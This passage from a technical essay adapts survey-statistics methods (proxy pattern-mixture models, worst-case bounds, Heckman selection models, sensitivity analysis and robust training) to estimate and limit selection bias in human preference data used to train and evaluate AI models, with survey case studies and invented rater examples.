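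The proxy pattern-mixture model uses such figures to estimate how large a hidden bias could be. Rebecca Andridge and Roderick Little introduced it in 2011 for surveys with missing answers. No published study appears to have applied it to AI feedback, so the evidence below comes from surveys, and the examples with raters and prompts are invented.

### How the model works

Martinez, West and Andridge describe the method in the International Association of Survey Statisticians' *The Survey Statistician* (2026). The method has four steps when applied to raters.

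1. Use the recorded judgments to fit a regression that predicts a rater's judgment from traits such as age and education. This prediction is the proxy.
2. Calculate the average proxy among the raters and in the target population. For the population, the average of each trait is enough.
3. Subtract the population's average from the raters' average, and divide by the standard deviation of the proxy among the raters. The result is the proxy gap.
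4. Multiply the proxy gap by a factor that depends on how well the proxy predicts the judgment and on what drives selection.

As a formula,

standardized bias = [(φ + (1 − φ)ρ) / (φρ + 1 − φ)] × (raters' average proxy − population's average proxy) / (standard deviation of the proxy).

Here ρ is the correlation between the proxy and the judgment among raters, not Meng's data defect correlation. The bias is measured in standard deviations of the judgment, so multiplying it by about 0.5 converts it to a win rate.

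The sensitivity parameter φ runs from 0 to 1 and describes what selection depends on. The model assumes that

P(judgment recorded) = g((1 − φ) × proxy + φ × judgment),

with the proxy and the judgment on the same scale. The function g can take almost any form, which spares the analyst from having to specify exactly how selection works.

If φ is 0, selection depends on the proxy and is ignorable. The judgments are skewed only because they are correlated with the proxy, so the factor is ρ and the bias is smaller than the proxy gap. If φ is 1, selection depends on the judgment alone. The proxy is skewed only because it is correlated with the judgment, so the factor is 1/ρ and the bias is larger than the proxy gap. If φ is 0.5, selection depends equally on the proxy and the judgment, and the factor is 1.

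The data contain no information about φ. Martinez and colleagues therefore advise analysts to report the range from φ = 0 to φ = 1, with φ = 0.5 as the central estimate. Their article prints the formula for the corrected average with the wrong sign. Their definition of the bias implies that the corrected average is the recorded average minus the bias.

### A worked example

Suppose 60% of raters prefer response A. The proxy also averages 60% among the raters, but 58% in the population. If ρ is 0.4, the standard deviation of the proxy is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the proxy gap is 0.02 / 0.2 = 0.1 standard deviations.

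| φ | Factor | Standardized bias | Bias in the win rate | Corrected win rate | Response ratio in favor of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 2 points | 58% | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.10 | 5 points | 55% | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 12.5 points | 47.5% | 1.7 |

Weighting by the same traits would remove about 2 points. Anything beyond that is hidden bias, which at φ = 1 is large enough to reverse the result.

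The last column is useful because few people know what φ = 1 means in practice. A developer can more easily judge whether people who prefer A could be 1.7 times as likely to respond as people who prefer B. Adarkwah Yiadom and Andridge (2024), in *Formulating the Proxy Pattern-Mixture Model as a Selection Model*, similarly translate φ into odds of responding. They applied this to an anxiety and depression score in a US Census Bureau survey, which about 18% of respondents had left incomplete. At φ = 1, the model implied that about 75% of people with the worst possible score had left it incomplete. They thought this was too extreme and suggested an upper limit of φ = 0.75 for that question. In the example above, the same limit would give a bias of 7.7 points and leave A ahead with 52%.

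The same φ also implies stronger selection when the proxy is weak. If ρ were 0.2 instead of 0.4, a proxy gap of 0.1 would imply a bias of 25 points at φ = 1. Martinez and colleagues therefore recommend a correlation above about 0.3 to 0.4.

Errors in the averages grow in the same way. With ρ = 0.4, each point of error in either average proxy changes the estimated bias by 2.5 points at φ = 0.5 and by more than 6 at φ = 1. With 1,000 raters, their average proxy has a margin of error of about 1.2 points from chance alone, which adds a margin of nearly 8 points to the estimated bias at φ = 1. A Bayesian version of the method includes this uncertainty in its intervals.

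### The version for proportions

The formula above assumes that judgments follow a bell curve, but a choice between A and B has only two values. Andridge and colleagues published a version for proportions in 2019. It assumes that each person has an unobserved leaning, which does follow a bell curve, and prefers A if that leaning is above zero. The analyst corrects the average leaning, then converts it back to a percentage. If the raters are a tiny share of the population and the proxy varies equally in both groups, the result is

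corrected win rate = Φ(Φ⁻¹(recorded win rate) − factor × proxy gap),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The full version also allows the proxy to vary more in one group than in the other, so it needs the population's variances and covariances as well as its averages.

In this version, ρ is the proxy's correlation with the leaning, which is higher than its correlation with the recorded choice. In the example, ρ rises from 0.4 to about 0.51. The estimated biases are then about 2, 4 and 8 points, so A keeps its majority even at φ = 1. A loses under the first version, so developers should use the version for proportions when analyzing win rates.

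Tests give this choice some support. *Assessing Non-Ignorable Selection Bias in Pre-Election Polling Estimates* (2022), a set of University of Michigan seminar slides, describes a comparison that treated smartphone users in a US survey as the sample. The version for proportions gave narrower ranges than the first version, yet its ranges contained the true bias for more outcomes, though still only 10 of the 16, compared with 8 for the first version.

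### Two vaccine surveys

In early 2021, two very large US surveys overestimated how many adults had received a COVID-19 vaccine. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse Survey had about 75,000 respondents per wave, fewer than 8% of those invited. The other survey, which Facebook ran with university researchers and Reinhart and Tibshirani defended, had about 250,000 respondents per week. By May, even after weighting, the Census Bureau's estimate was 14 percentage points too high and Facebook's was 17 points too high.

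In *Using Proxy Pattern-Mixture Models to Explain Bias in Estimates*, Andridge (2023) tested whether the model could have revealed the bias in the vaccination estimates. She used age, gender, education, race and ethnicity to predict vaccination, and took population figures for these characteristics from the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The correlation between this prediction, called the proxy, and actual vaccination was only about 0.25 at first, when few groups were eligible, but later rose to slightly above 0.5.

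Her estimates had the right direction in every wave of both surveys. Her 95% intervals, which treated all values of φ as equally plausible, always contained the official vaccination rate, while the intervals from the surveys' own weighted estimates contained it only twice. At φ = 0.5, her estimates for the Facebook survey were close to the official rate throughout. For the Census Bureau's survey, they were too low in the earlier waves and very close in the last two.

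Getting the direction right is limited evidence for the method, because every φ from 0 to 1 gives a positive factor, so the estimated bias always has the same direction as the proxy gap. The respondents' demographics suggested that they were more likely than average to be vaccinated, so ordinary weighting would also have lowered the estimate. The more useful finding is that weighting still left an overestimate, and the method's range was wide enough to include this remaining bias. Andridge also did this analysis after the official figures were available.

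The intervals can be too wide to be of much use. When Andridge applied the model to vaccine hesitancy, which has no official benchmark, the intervals averaged about 40 points wide for the Census Bureau's survey and 30 for Facebook's.

The model works much better with strong predictors. West and Andridge applied it to 2020 US election polls in states including Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania. According to Martinez and colleagues, it raised the estimates of Donald Trump's support and in many cases brought them closer to the result. Party and ideology predict votes so well that ρ was at least 0.9. Probably no trait predicts a choice between two AI responses nearly as well.

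### A German test with ten outcomes

Hammon and Zinn (2025), in *Validating an Index of Selection Bias for Proportions in Non-Probability Samples*, provide the clearest test by researchers who did not develop the method. They treated 10,963 respondents to a German social survey as the whole population. Their biased sample was the 3,381 respondents who used the internet privately and were strongly interested in politics. They could therefore calculate the true bias for ten outcomes and compare it with the model's estimates. The table shows six of these outcomes, with biases in percentage points.

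| Outcome | True bias | ρ | Proxy gap | Estimate at φ = 0.5 | Range from φ = 0 to φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net income above €1,500 a month | 17.9 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 16.1 | 11.8 to 21.5 |
| Good personal finances | 9.5 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 12.7 | 4.4 to 32.5 |
| Voted in the last federal election | 8.6 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 6.1 | 1.9 to 19.3 |
| Labor union member | 2.2 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 3.0 | 0.5 to 10.7 |
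| Catholic | −2.2 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 1.7 | 0.9 to 2.4 |
| Has children | −1.2 | 0.71 | 0.003 | 0.6 | 0.3 to 1.0 |

The range contained the true bias for eight of the ten outcomes, though some of those eight ranges were wide enough to make this easy. The range for good personal finances, for example, was 4 to 33 points.

Subtracting the bias estimated at φ = 0.5 would have reduced the average error across all ten outcomes from 7.7 points to 2.3. Using φ = 0, which assumes ignorable selection, would have reduced it to 4.5, and using φ = 1 would have raised it to about 10. The best φ depends on how people enter the sample, so these results don't show that 0.5 is a good value for chatbot raters. But they are a good reason to treat φ = 1 as an extreme case and not as a cautious default.

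In the published version of their simulation study, Boonstra, Little and colleagues (2021) also found that an index based on this model tracked the true bias better than other diagnostics, even when they assumed the wrong φ. One of those diagnostics, the R-indicator, does not use the judgments.

### When the proxies match

The two failures in the German test, being Catholic and having children, point to the model's main weakness. The bias is a factor multiplied by the proxy gap. If the gap is zero, the estimated bias is zero whatever φ is. (In the version for proportions, the variances must match too, which is why the estimates for having children were slightly above zero.)

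Suppose half of a chatbot's users are busy. Busy users prefer the shorter of two answers 70% of the time and other users 40%, so the shorter answer's true win rate is 55%. If 1% of busy users and 3% of the others give a judgment, the recorded win rate is 47.5%, so the shorter answer appears to lose. The developer has recorded age, language and subscription type, which predict preferences fairly well but are unrelated to being busy. The raters therefore match the population on all three traits and on the proxy built from them. The model estimates no bias at φ = 0, 0.5 or 1, and a better proxy built from the same traits would not change that.

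Matching proxies are still evidence against some kinds of selection. If users decided whether to respond based on the judgment itself, those who prefer longer answers would be overrepresented, and so would the traits that go with that preference. With ρ = 0.4, a bias of 7.5 points, or 0.15 standard deviations, should produce a proxy gap of about 0.06, which a developer with many thousands of raters could detect. Finding no gap would make direct selection on the judgment less plausible but would not rule out selection on busyness, because busyness is unrelated to the traits in the proxy.

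A high ρ can make the result more misleading, because it narrows the range. For having children, ρ was 0.71 and the model estimated a bias of at most 1 point in the wrong direction. The actual errors for both failed outcomes were only about 1 and 2 points, but the method doesn't guarantee that errors will be small. Hammon and Zinn recommend reporting the proxy gap alongside ρ and treating a small estimated bias with caution if the gap is small and ρ is high.

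They also found that, for both outcomes, the judgment and the proxy had opposite effects on selection, which the model rules out by keeping φ between 0 and 1. The method's developers suggest handling such cases by extending the range to φ = −∞, where the factor is −1. The extended range was wide enough for being Catholic but not for having children, where the number multiplied by the factor was close to zero and reversing its sign made little difference.

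### Applying the model to raters

To use the model on paid raters, a developer would need traits that predict the raters' preferences and that a census or large survey measures in the same way. Demographics may not be enough. Hammon and Zinn also analyzed four political questions that a German polling company had embedded in online articles. Demographics gave correlations of only about 0.15, so they had to add people's worries about their finances and about immigration, which a national household survey also covered. The intervals were still very wide because the samples were unusual. For one question, 72% of respondents were men and the average age was 66.

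Attitudes toward AI would be a natural addition for raters. Chatbot use is another option, but the earlier weighting example shows how the model can fail. Weighting by chatbot use removed the entire bias of 13.5 points, and the proxy model gives the same figure at φ = 0. However, only 50 of the 1,000 raters are non-users, so chatbot use explains little of the variation in the raters' judgments, and ρ is 0.14. At φ = 0.5, the formula for averages gives an impossible bias of 96 points, and the version for proportions gives about 44. The developer should recruit more non-users before trying to estimate hidden bias this way.

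The method is more promising when the target population is a company's current users. The company's logs cover all of them, including those who never rate anything, and past behavior may predict preferences better than age does. A user who often asks for shorter answers probably prefers them in comparisons too.

A company could also estimate φ from its own past data. Martinez and colleagues describe a study of early estimates of business turnover at Statistics Netherlands, where this approach gave the lowest errors in several sectors. A company that once followed up a random sample of nonrespondents could find the φ that would have given the right correction, then use it for later batches. This would work only if users' reasons for responding stayed much the same.

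Since most pairs of responses get a single judgment, the developer would have to apply the model to a pooled quantity, such as how often raters choose the more cautious response. *Assessing Selection Bias in Regression Coefficients Estimated from Non-Probability Samples* (West, Little and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to regression coefficients, which is a step closer to a reward model. For example, a developer could estimate how much selection has exaggerated the preference for lists. The same factor now multiplies the difference between the proxy's regression coefficients in the sample and among people outside it. The method needs traits that predict the judgment but are not in the regression. Raters' traits would qualify, because a reward model normally uses only the prompt and the response. However, a reward model has far too many parameters to correct one by one.

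### Applying the model to prompts

For prompts, the proxy could be an AI model's prediction of which response people would prefer. A developer could have the model compare a pair of responses to every logged prompt, then check whether its predictions differ between the prompts that raters judged and the rest.

Such a proxy might be just strong enough. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that an AI judge agreed with human preferences on 68.3% of comparisons. If the judge and the raters each choose either side half the time, their choices have a correlation of 2 × 0.683 − 1, or about 0.37.

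Researchers already combine AI verdicts with human ones through prediction-powered inference, which uses a small set of human judgments to correct predictions on a much larger set. Its standard form doesn't allow for nonignorable selection. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) tested versions of the method after making expensive homes 2, 5 or 10 times as likely as cheaper ones to have their prices recorded, and every version gave biased estimates. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most such work on AI evaluation also assumes that the choice of what to judge doesn't depend on preferences already observed. The proxy model would let developers vary the assumption about selection instead of fixing it at φ = 0.

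The model is most useful when few judgments are missing. In the earlier audit of 1,000 random prompts, raters judged 850 and preferred the cautious response on 52% of those. Without further assumptions, its win rate for all 1,000 could be from 44% to 59%. Suppose the AI judge picks the cautious response on 50% of the judged prompts and 60% of the skipped ones. The proxy gap between judged and skipped prompts is then −0.1 / 0.5 = −0.2. With ρ = 0.37, the model gives these results.

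| φ | Estimated win rate on the 150 skipped prompts | Estimated win rate on all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 54% |
| 1 | 79% | 56% |

With the simpler formula for averages, the range for all prompts shrinks from 15 points to about 4. The narrower range depends on the AI judge being about as accurate on skipped prompts as on judged ones, which the developer can't check without more human judgments. If raters skipped questions about medicines and the judge had learned its preferences from everyday questions, its verdicts on the skipped prompts could be wrong in a consistent direction. Paying experts to judge even 50 of the 150 skipped prompts would be a better use of effort than refining the proxy.

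## Bounding the bias under stated assumptions

The proxy method can miss selection on unrecorded traits, so a developer may prefer to calculate the range of win rates that fit both the data and a stated assumption about the missing judgments. Weaker assumptions are easier to defend but give wider ranges.

### Worst-case bounds

Suppose 5% of users respond and 60% of them prefer response A. The population win rate is then

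0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × (win rate among people who did not respond).

The data contain nothing about the win rate among people who did not respond. It could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the population win rate could be anything from 3% to 98%. The width of this range equals the share of people who did not respond, so collecting more judgments at the same response rate doesn't narrow it.

According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran used such bounds for missing survey data in 1953 but abandoned them because they were often too conservative. The economist Charles Manski later revived the idea. In *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, Dominitz and Manski (2024) apply it to a *New York Times*/Siena College presidential poll of 1,532 registered voters. Among those who chose Joe Biden or Donald Trump, 54.4% supported Trump,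 with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. But only about 1.4% of the people the pollsters called had responded. With no assumption about the nonrespondents, Dominitz and Manski put Trump's support at 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points. They also note that weighting by demographics is useless here because it gives no information about how nonrespondents with the same traits would vote.

Bounds don't indicate which values inside them are most plausible, as *Bounding MrP* (2026) acknowledges in an application to public opinion. But sometimes one bound is enough to make a decision. For example, a developer who will drop a feature if more than a quarter of users might dislike it needs only the upper bound on dislike.

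One way to narrow the range is to assume the direction of selection, which statisticians call a monotonicity assumption. If people who prefer A are at least as likely to respond as people who prefer B, A's true win rate can't exceed the recorded 60%, and the range becomes 3% to 60%. If they are at most as likely to respond, the range is 60% to 98%, so A wins throughout the range.

Assuming the direction of the bias is a strong commitment for a developer who hasn't measured it. The Airbnb and Norwegian experiments show how easily such an assumption can be wrong.

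Another option is to assume a limit on how much nonrespondents differ from respondents. In the poll, Dominitz and Manski assume that nonrespondents are up to 10 points less favorable to Trump. Their estimate becomes 49.5%, with a margin of error of 5.1 points instead of 49.3. Almost all of that reduction comes from the assumption, so the result is only as credible as the 10-point limit.

### The tipping point

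The response ratio is often easier to judge than the opinions of people who never responded. Let p be A's recorded win rate and k the response ratio in favor of A. Reversing the earlier formula for the recorded win rate gives

population win rate = p / (p + k(1 − p)).

If p is 60% and k is 1.5, the population is evenly split. If k is any larger, a majority prefers B. In general, the tipping point for k is p / (1 − p), the recorded odds of A.

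| Recorded win rate of A | Tipping point | Population win rate if k is between 1/1.5 and 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 1.08 | 42% to 62% |
| 55% | 1.2 | 45% to 65% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 50% to 69% |
| 70% | 2.3 | 61% to 78% |
| 80% | 4 | 73% to 86% |
| 90% | 9 | 86% to 93% |

A 52% win rate for A is fragile however many raters the developer has. The majority would disappear if people who prefer A were 1.08 times as likely to respond as people who prefer B, and a difference that small could easily arise. At a 90% win rate, they would have to be nine times as likely to respond.

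Random error makes the tipping point less certain. With 1,000 independent judgments, a recorded 60% has a margin of error of about 3 points, so a cautious developer would calculate the tipping point from 57%, which gives 1.3.

The same calculation works for reward scores, because the gap between two Bradley-Terry scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that the higher-scored item is preferred. A gap of 0.41 corresponds to a tipping point of 1.5. If a reward model reproduces the recorded win rates, a developer can list the pairs whose order a given response ratio could reverse.

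### Choosing a range for the response ratio

Calculating a range of win rates requires an assumption about k, unlike calculating the tipping point. Measured traits can help a developer choose a limit for k. In the earlier weighting example, chatbot users were 19 times as likely as non-users to be raters, and the recorded win rate was 68.5% instead of 55%. The response ratio was only about 1.8 because chatbot use predicted raters' preferences only moderately well. A developer who has already weighted by chatbot use might allow k to reach 1.8 if some unmeasured trait could be equally important.

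An audit provides more direct evidence. In the earlier follow-up of nonrespondents, A's recorded win rate was 60%, and the corrected estimate was 52%, plus or minus 5 points. That implies a response ratio of about 1.4 (range 1.1 to 1.7). The developer could apply this range to later batches collected in the same way from similar users.

Randomized rewards also help, but they require an assumption about people who refuse every reward. In the two-arm example, k for the small-reward group is about 1.3 if the remaining users resemble the extra raters, and 1.9 if the trend continues. A developer who finds both assumptions plausible should use a range that includes both figures.

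The main objection to using measured traits as a guide is that an unmeasured driver may be stronger than any of them. Developers record age and country because they are easy to record, even if they have little to do with whether a user clicks a rating button. The strongest driver may be the user's reaction to the response itself, as it seemed to be for Yahoo's radio listeners. Several weak drivers can also combine, so two independent drivers that each produce a response ratio of 1.3 could together produce a ratio of about 1.7.

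I think this objection is right, so measured traits can show that a result is fragile but not that it is safe. If leaving out a known trait would change the winner, the developer has good reason to worry about unknown ones. If no known trait comes close to doing so, the developer still needs an audit or a randomized experiment to rule out a large response ratio.

### Modeling responses and judgments together

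Selection models replace a range with a single estimate. The best known is one that the economist James Heckman published in the 1970s. It treats responding and answering as two connected processes:

a person responds if a + u > 0

the person's answer is b + v.

Here a and b depend on measured traits, while u and v stand for everything unmeasured. The model assumes that u and v follow bell curves with a correlation r. If r is zero, selection is ignorable. Otherwise, the average answer among respondents is

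b + r × σ × λ(a),

where σ is the standard deviation of v, and λ(a) is the height of the standard bell curve at a, divided by the area to the left of a. This correction is large for kinds of people who rarely respond and close to zero for kinds who nearly always do. Heckman's method first estimates a from who responds, then includes λ(a) in the regression for the answers.

The analyst ideally has an excluded variable, such as a randomized reward, that affects whether people respond but not what they answer. This makes it possible to separate the correction from the ordinary effects of traits. Without an excluded variable, the same traits appear in both parts of the model, and the analyst has to rely on the exact shape of λ.

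Even with an excluded variable, the estimate still depends on the assumed shape of the model. A version of the model for binary choices fits the two-arm example exactly when r is about 0.23, and it gives a population win rate of 47%. The earlier straight-line extrapolation gave 44%, and assuming that the remaining users resembled the extra raters gave 54%. All three fit the data equally well, but they imply different winners because the first two estimates are below 50% and the third is above it.

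Qiu and colleagues prove that assumptions about the shape of the outcome distribution can identify a causal effect even when selection removes a whole range of outcomes from the data. Their result covers continuous outcomes, such as a health score, from a family of smooth distributions that includes the normal distribution. When people choose between A and B, the distribution describes their underlying strength of preference, which nobody observes, so its shape is much harder to check.

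*Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (Lafférs, Mintal and Sutóris, 2026) extends a related model to answers on a scale, such as "very satisfied" to "not at all satisfied". It uses a sign of how willing respondents were to take part instead of a randomized reward. In the 2024 American National Election Study, respondents rated the interview on a seven-level scale. The model treats those who disliked it as more similar to nonrespondents, then extends the pattern to nonrespondents themselves. An excluded variable can help but isn't required.

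With an assumed nonresponse rate of 65%, the estimated correlation was 0.47 for life satisfaction, and the share of people only slightly satisfied or not satisfied with their lives rose from 11% to 31%. The correlation was 0.26 for the importance of religion, 0.14 for views of the national economy, and statistically indistinguishable from zero for trust in the media, the accuracy of vote counts, the importance of abortion and the death penalty. Selection can therefore be severe on one question and slight on another in the same survey, and it may also differ between rater preferences for caution and for formatting.

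There are reasons to doubt the size of these corrections. Gloomy people might give low ratings to both their lives and the interview, which would produce a correlation even if they responded as readily as everyone else. The correction also raised the share of people with a great deal of trust in the media from 4% to 10%, although the estimated correlation was only 0.05. Some of the changes may therefore come from other parts of the model rather than from selection. Lafférs and colleagues present the life-satisfaction result as an illustration, not a definitive reassessment.

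Developers could try something similar by asking raters how willing they would be to do the task again. The nearest existing method for AI feedback is Wang and colleagues' ImplicitRM. It assumes that liking and copying are independent, which in Heckman's terms fixes r at zero, so it can't estimate the kind of selection that r measures.

### How strong an unmeasured trait must be

Instead of modeling the whole selection process, an analyst can ask how strongly an unmeasured trait would have to predict both responding and answering. Bjelac, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models*, derive a limit on the bias with three factors:

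largest bias = scale × strength in the outcome × strength in selection.

The scale can be computed from the data, but the analyst has to assume the two strengths. Bjelac and colleagues study differences between groups, but the formula is simple for a win rate with no measured traits. The scale is the standard deviation of the recorded judgments. The strength in the outcome is the square root of the share of the judgments' variation that the unmeasured trait explains. The strength in selection is the standard deviation, among respondents, of the weights that would correct for the trait, after those weights are scaled to average 1.

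The earlier example of busy users shows how this works. Half of all users are busy, but only a quarter of respondents are. The correct weights are therefore 2 for busy respondents and 0.67 for others, with a standard deviation of 0.58. Busy users prefer the shorter answer 70% of the time and others 40%, so busyness explains about 7% of the variation in recorded judgments. The square root of 0.07 is about 0.26, and the largest bias is

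0.50 × 0.26 × 0.58 ≈ 0.075.

This limit equals the actual bias in the example, 7.5 points, which the proxy method estimated as zero. A trait that explains only 7% of the variation was enough to make the more popular answer lose. The limit and the bias are equal here because busyness has only two values. With more complicated traits, the bias is usually smaller than the limit.

Bjelac and colleagues applied their method to the gender wage gap in the American Community Survey, where some workers do not report their wages. They estimated that, among college graduates, women earned about 12% less than men after adjusting for measured traits. To eliminate this gap, an unmeasured trait would have to explain at least 6.3% of the remaining variation in both wages and people's tendency to report them, much more than any recorded trait explained. Leaving out marital status, the most influential recorded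 trait, changed the estimate by only about half a percentage point.

Education predicted both wages and reporting more strongly than marital status did, but leaving it out had almost no effect because its relationships with wages and with reporting were barely aligned. The bias therefore doesn't depend on strength alone. Bjelac and colleagues also stress that the analysis does not show how plausible the assumed strengths are. Comparing them with the strengths of measured traits has the weakness described above, and that weakness is worse for preference data if the recorded traits hardly predict judgments.

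### Bounds for a trained predictor

Developers often want to know how badly a trained model will perform for people missing from its training data. The closest result comes from medicine, where *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (Liu, Wang and Altman, 2026) calculates an upper limit on a model's average error in the target population.

The method reweights the sample by selection traits whose full population distribution is available, such as age. For the other selection traits, it assumes a worst case in which each combination of patient features and outcome is as common as it is in the group where it occurs most often.

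In the weighting example with chatbot users, suppose a reward model predicts that everyone prefers response A, which is wrong for 30% of chatbot users and 60% of non-users. Its error rate is 31.5% among the raters, 95% of whom use chatbots, and 45% in a population with equal numbers of both groups. The method's limit is 60%, the error rate in the worse group. With a single trait, the developer could weight the results instead. The limit is more useful when there are several traits and only their averages and variances are available, because those figures don't show how the traits combine.

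The guarantee has demanding conditions:

- Once the selection traits are held fixed, selection must not depend on the outcome or on the other features.
- The analyst must have all of these traits for the people in the sample, full population data on at least one, and population averages and variances for the rest.
- Every kind of case in the population must have some chance of entering the sample.

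The first two assumptions rule out selection that depends on an unrecorded cause, such as busyness, or on a user's reaction to a response. The method therefore handles incomplete data about the population, but not selection that is nonignorable given everything recorded about the raters.

Liu and colleagues tested the limit by simulating selection among about 256,000 participants in All of Us, a large US health research program. The limit was valid in 97% of tests, compared with 82% for the next best method. This comparison favors the new method because the alternatives aim to estimate the error, and a good estimate will often fall slightly below the truth. The alternatives were closer to the truth on average, but a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release may reasonably prefer a figure that is too pessimistic.

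Liu and colleagues also tested the limit on real selection, comparing patients at one Boston hospital with All of Us participants. For predicting high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes, the limit was close to the actual increase in error. In other tests, small samples and strong selection sometimes made the limit invalid. The main experiments used simple models and a small number of categorical features, and they leave large language models to future work. A reward model reads long texts, so it would be very hard to estimate how common each combination of features and judgment is in each group.

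### Training against the worst case

If a developer can state a plausible range of selection, it can try to train a model that performs acceptably anywhere in that range. This approach, called distributionally robust optimization, aims to minimize the model's error on whichever population in the range is least favorable to it.

*Learning from a Biased Sample* (Sahoo, Lei and Wager, 2022) defines the range with a sensitivity parameter, Γ. Among people with the same measured traits, the chance that an outcome is recorded may be between 1/Γ and Γ times the average. In the least favorable population, the cases that the model predicts worst get weight Γ and the rest get weight 1/Γ. If Γ is 2, the worst-predicted third count double and the others count half. Sahoo and colleagues train one neural network to make predictions and another to find the cutoff between these two groups.

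Researchers tested the method on two US health surveys from 2021. They trained models to predict anxiety and depression scores from the Census Bureau's online survey, which had a response rate of 2% to 10%, then tested them on a telephone survey with a response rate of 44%. As Γ rose, error increased on the online survey and fell on the telephone survey, until Γ became too large and error increased on both. The telephone survey was an imperfect benchmark because more than half of the people contacted did not respond, and people may answer questions about their mental health differently by phone.

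This result makes Γ hard to choose in practice. A developer normally chooses settings by testing on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Error on that data rises with Γ, so the developer would choose no robustness. Choosing Γ well requires outside data, such as a random audit.

Applied to a reward model, the same idea shrinks the score gaps between responses. Suppose the developer allows a response ratio between 1/1.5 and 1.5 separately for each pair. Under the usual training loss, the safest prediction is the possible win rate closest to 50%. A recorded win rate of 80% becomes 73%, and the score gap falls from 1.39 to 0.98. A recorded win rate of 60% becomes 50%, and the gap falls to zero. Robust training subtracts ln 1.5, or 0.41, from every gap, and gaps smaller than that become zero.

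Reducing the reward gap limits how strongly reinforcement learning can exploit a doubtful preference. At β = 0.1, reducing the gap by 0.41 lowers the odds of the favored response by a factor of about 58. But this can also erase real preferences. If there was no selection and 60% of users truly prefer A, A gets no advantage.

Robust training also doesn't correct a consistent skew. Suppose selection favors cautious responses by a factor of 1.5 on every pair. If users are evenly split on one pair, the recorded win rate for caution is 60%, and robust training restores the correct 50%. If only 31% of users prefer caution on another pair, the recorded figure is 40%, and robust training moves it to 50%, further from the true 31%. A developer who has good evidence of the skew's direction should correct for that skew instead of training against selection in both directions.

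Several methods apply robust optimization directly to language models. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) finds that standard direct preference optimization performs worse when the preferences used for testing differ from those used for training, and that two robust versions do better. It also notes that worst-case training is especially hard at the scale of a language model, so both versions use tractable approximations.

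*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) separates three kinds of change between training and use: changes in the mix of groups, in the prompts within a group, and in how people judge the same pair. Each has its own limit, called a radius. With a radius of 0.1 for judgments, for example, a recorded win rate of 60% can be anywhere from 50% to 70%. The method matched or outperformed earlier ones in tests with several kinds of change. Separate radii are useful for selection bias because a developer may have good evidence about the mix of prompts but very little about who responds.

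However, all these ranges are centered on the recorded data. Some methods only change the weights of recorded comparisons, so a topic with no comparisons still has a weight of zero. Jian and Yang also allow small changes to the numerical representation of a prompt, but they keep the response pairs fixed and start from the recorded judgments. That might help with a reworded coding question, but it gives no evidence of what people want from an answer about combining medicines if the data contain no such questions. Small groups are also a problem because the error in Jian and Yang's theoretical guarantee shrinks roughly with the fourth root of the size of the smallest group, so halving the error could take 16 times as many comparisons from that group.

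*Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts* (2025) instead gives more weight to training examples that resemble a target distribution of responses people prefer. When data from that distribution are scarce, it suggests substituting responses from a strong model such as GPT-4. This may improve quality, but a developer worried about missing raters would be replacing those raters' preferences with whatever GPT-4 tends to write.

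### Doubly robust training

In statistics on missing data, a doubly robust method combines a model of the answers with a model of who responds, and it gives the right result in large samples if either model is correct. Frauen and colleagues' method for ranking language models has this form, and it requires ignorable selection.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, use "doubly robust" differently. They estimate how often people would prefer a new model's responses to those of a reference model. They use a preference model to predict which of two responses people prefer, then correct these predictions using the recorded judgments, giving more weight to responses that the new model is more likely to write than the reference model. The method works if either the preference model or the description of the reference model is correct.

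Combining a preference model with weights can help with two common problems. People's choices may not fit the Bradley-Terry formula, for instance if they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and developers may not know exactly which model wrote the responses in a public dataset. The remaining error depends on the product of the errors in the preference model and the weights. If the preference model is off by 10 points and the weights are off by 20%, the result is off by about 2 points. However, the weights become enormous for responses that the reference model rarely writes, which makes the result unstable. Xu and colleagues cap the weights to limit this, but capping brings back some bias.

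Neither part describes who gave judgments. The method treats every comparison as having a recorded judgment and averages over the prompts in the dataset. Suppose 60% of raters prefer response A but 52% of the target population does. A preference model that predicts 60% fits the recorded judgments perfectly, so the average correction is zero and the 8-point error remains. If the developer obtained judgments from a random sample of the people who had not responded, the predictions would no longer fit. A version of the method that weighted each judgment by its known chance of selection could then correct the error.
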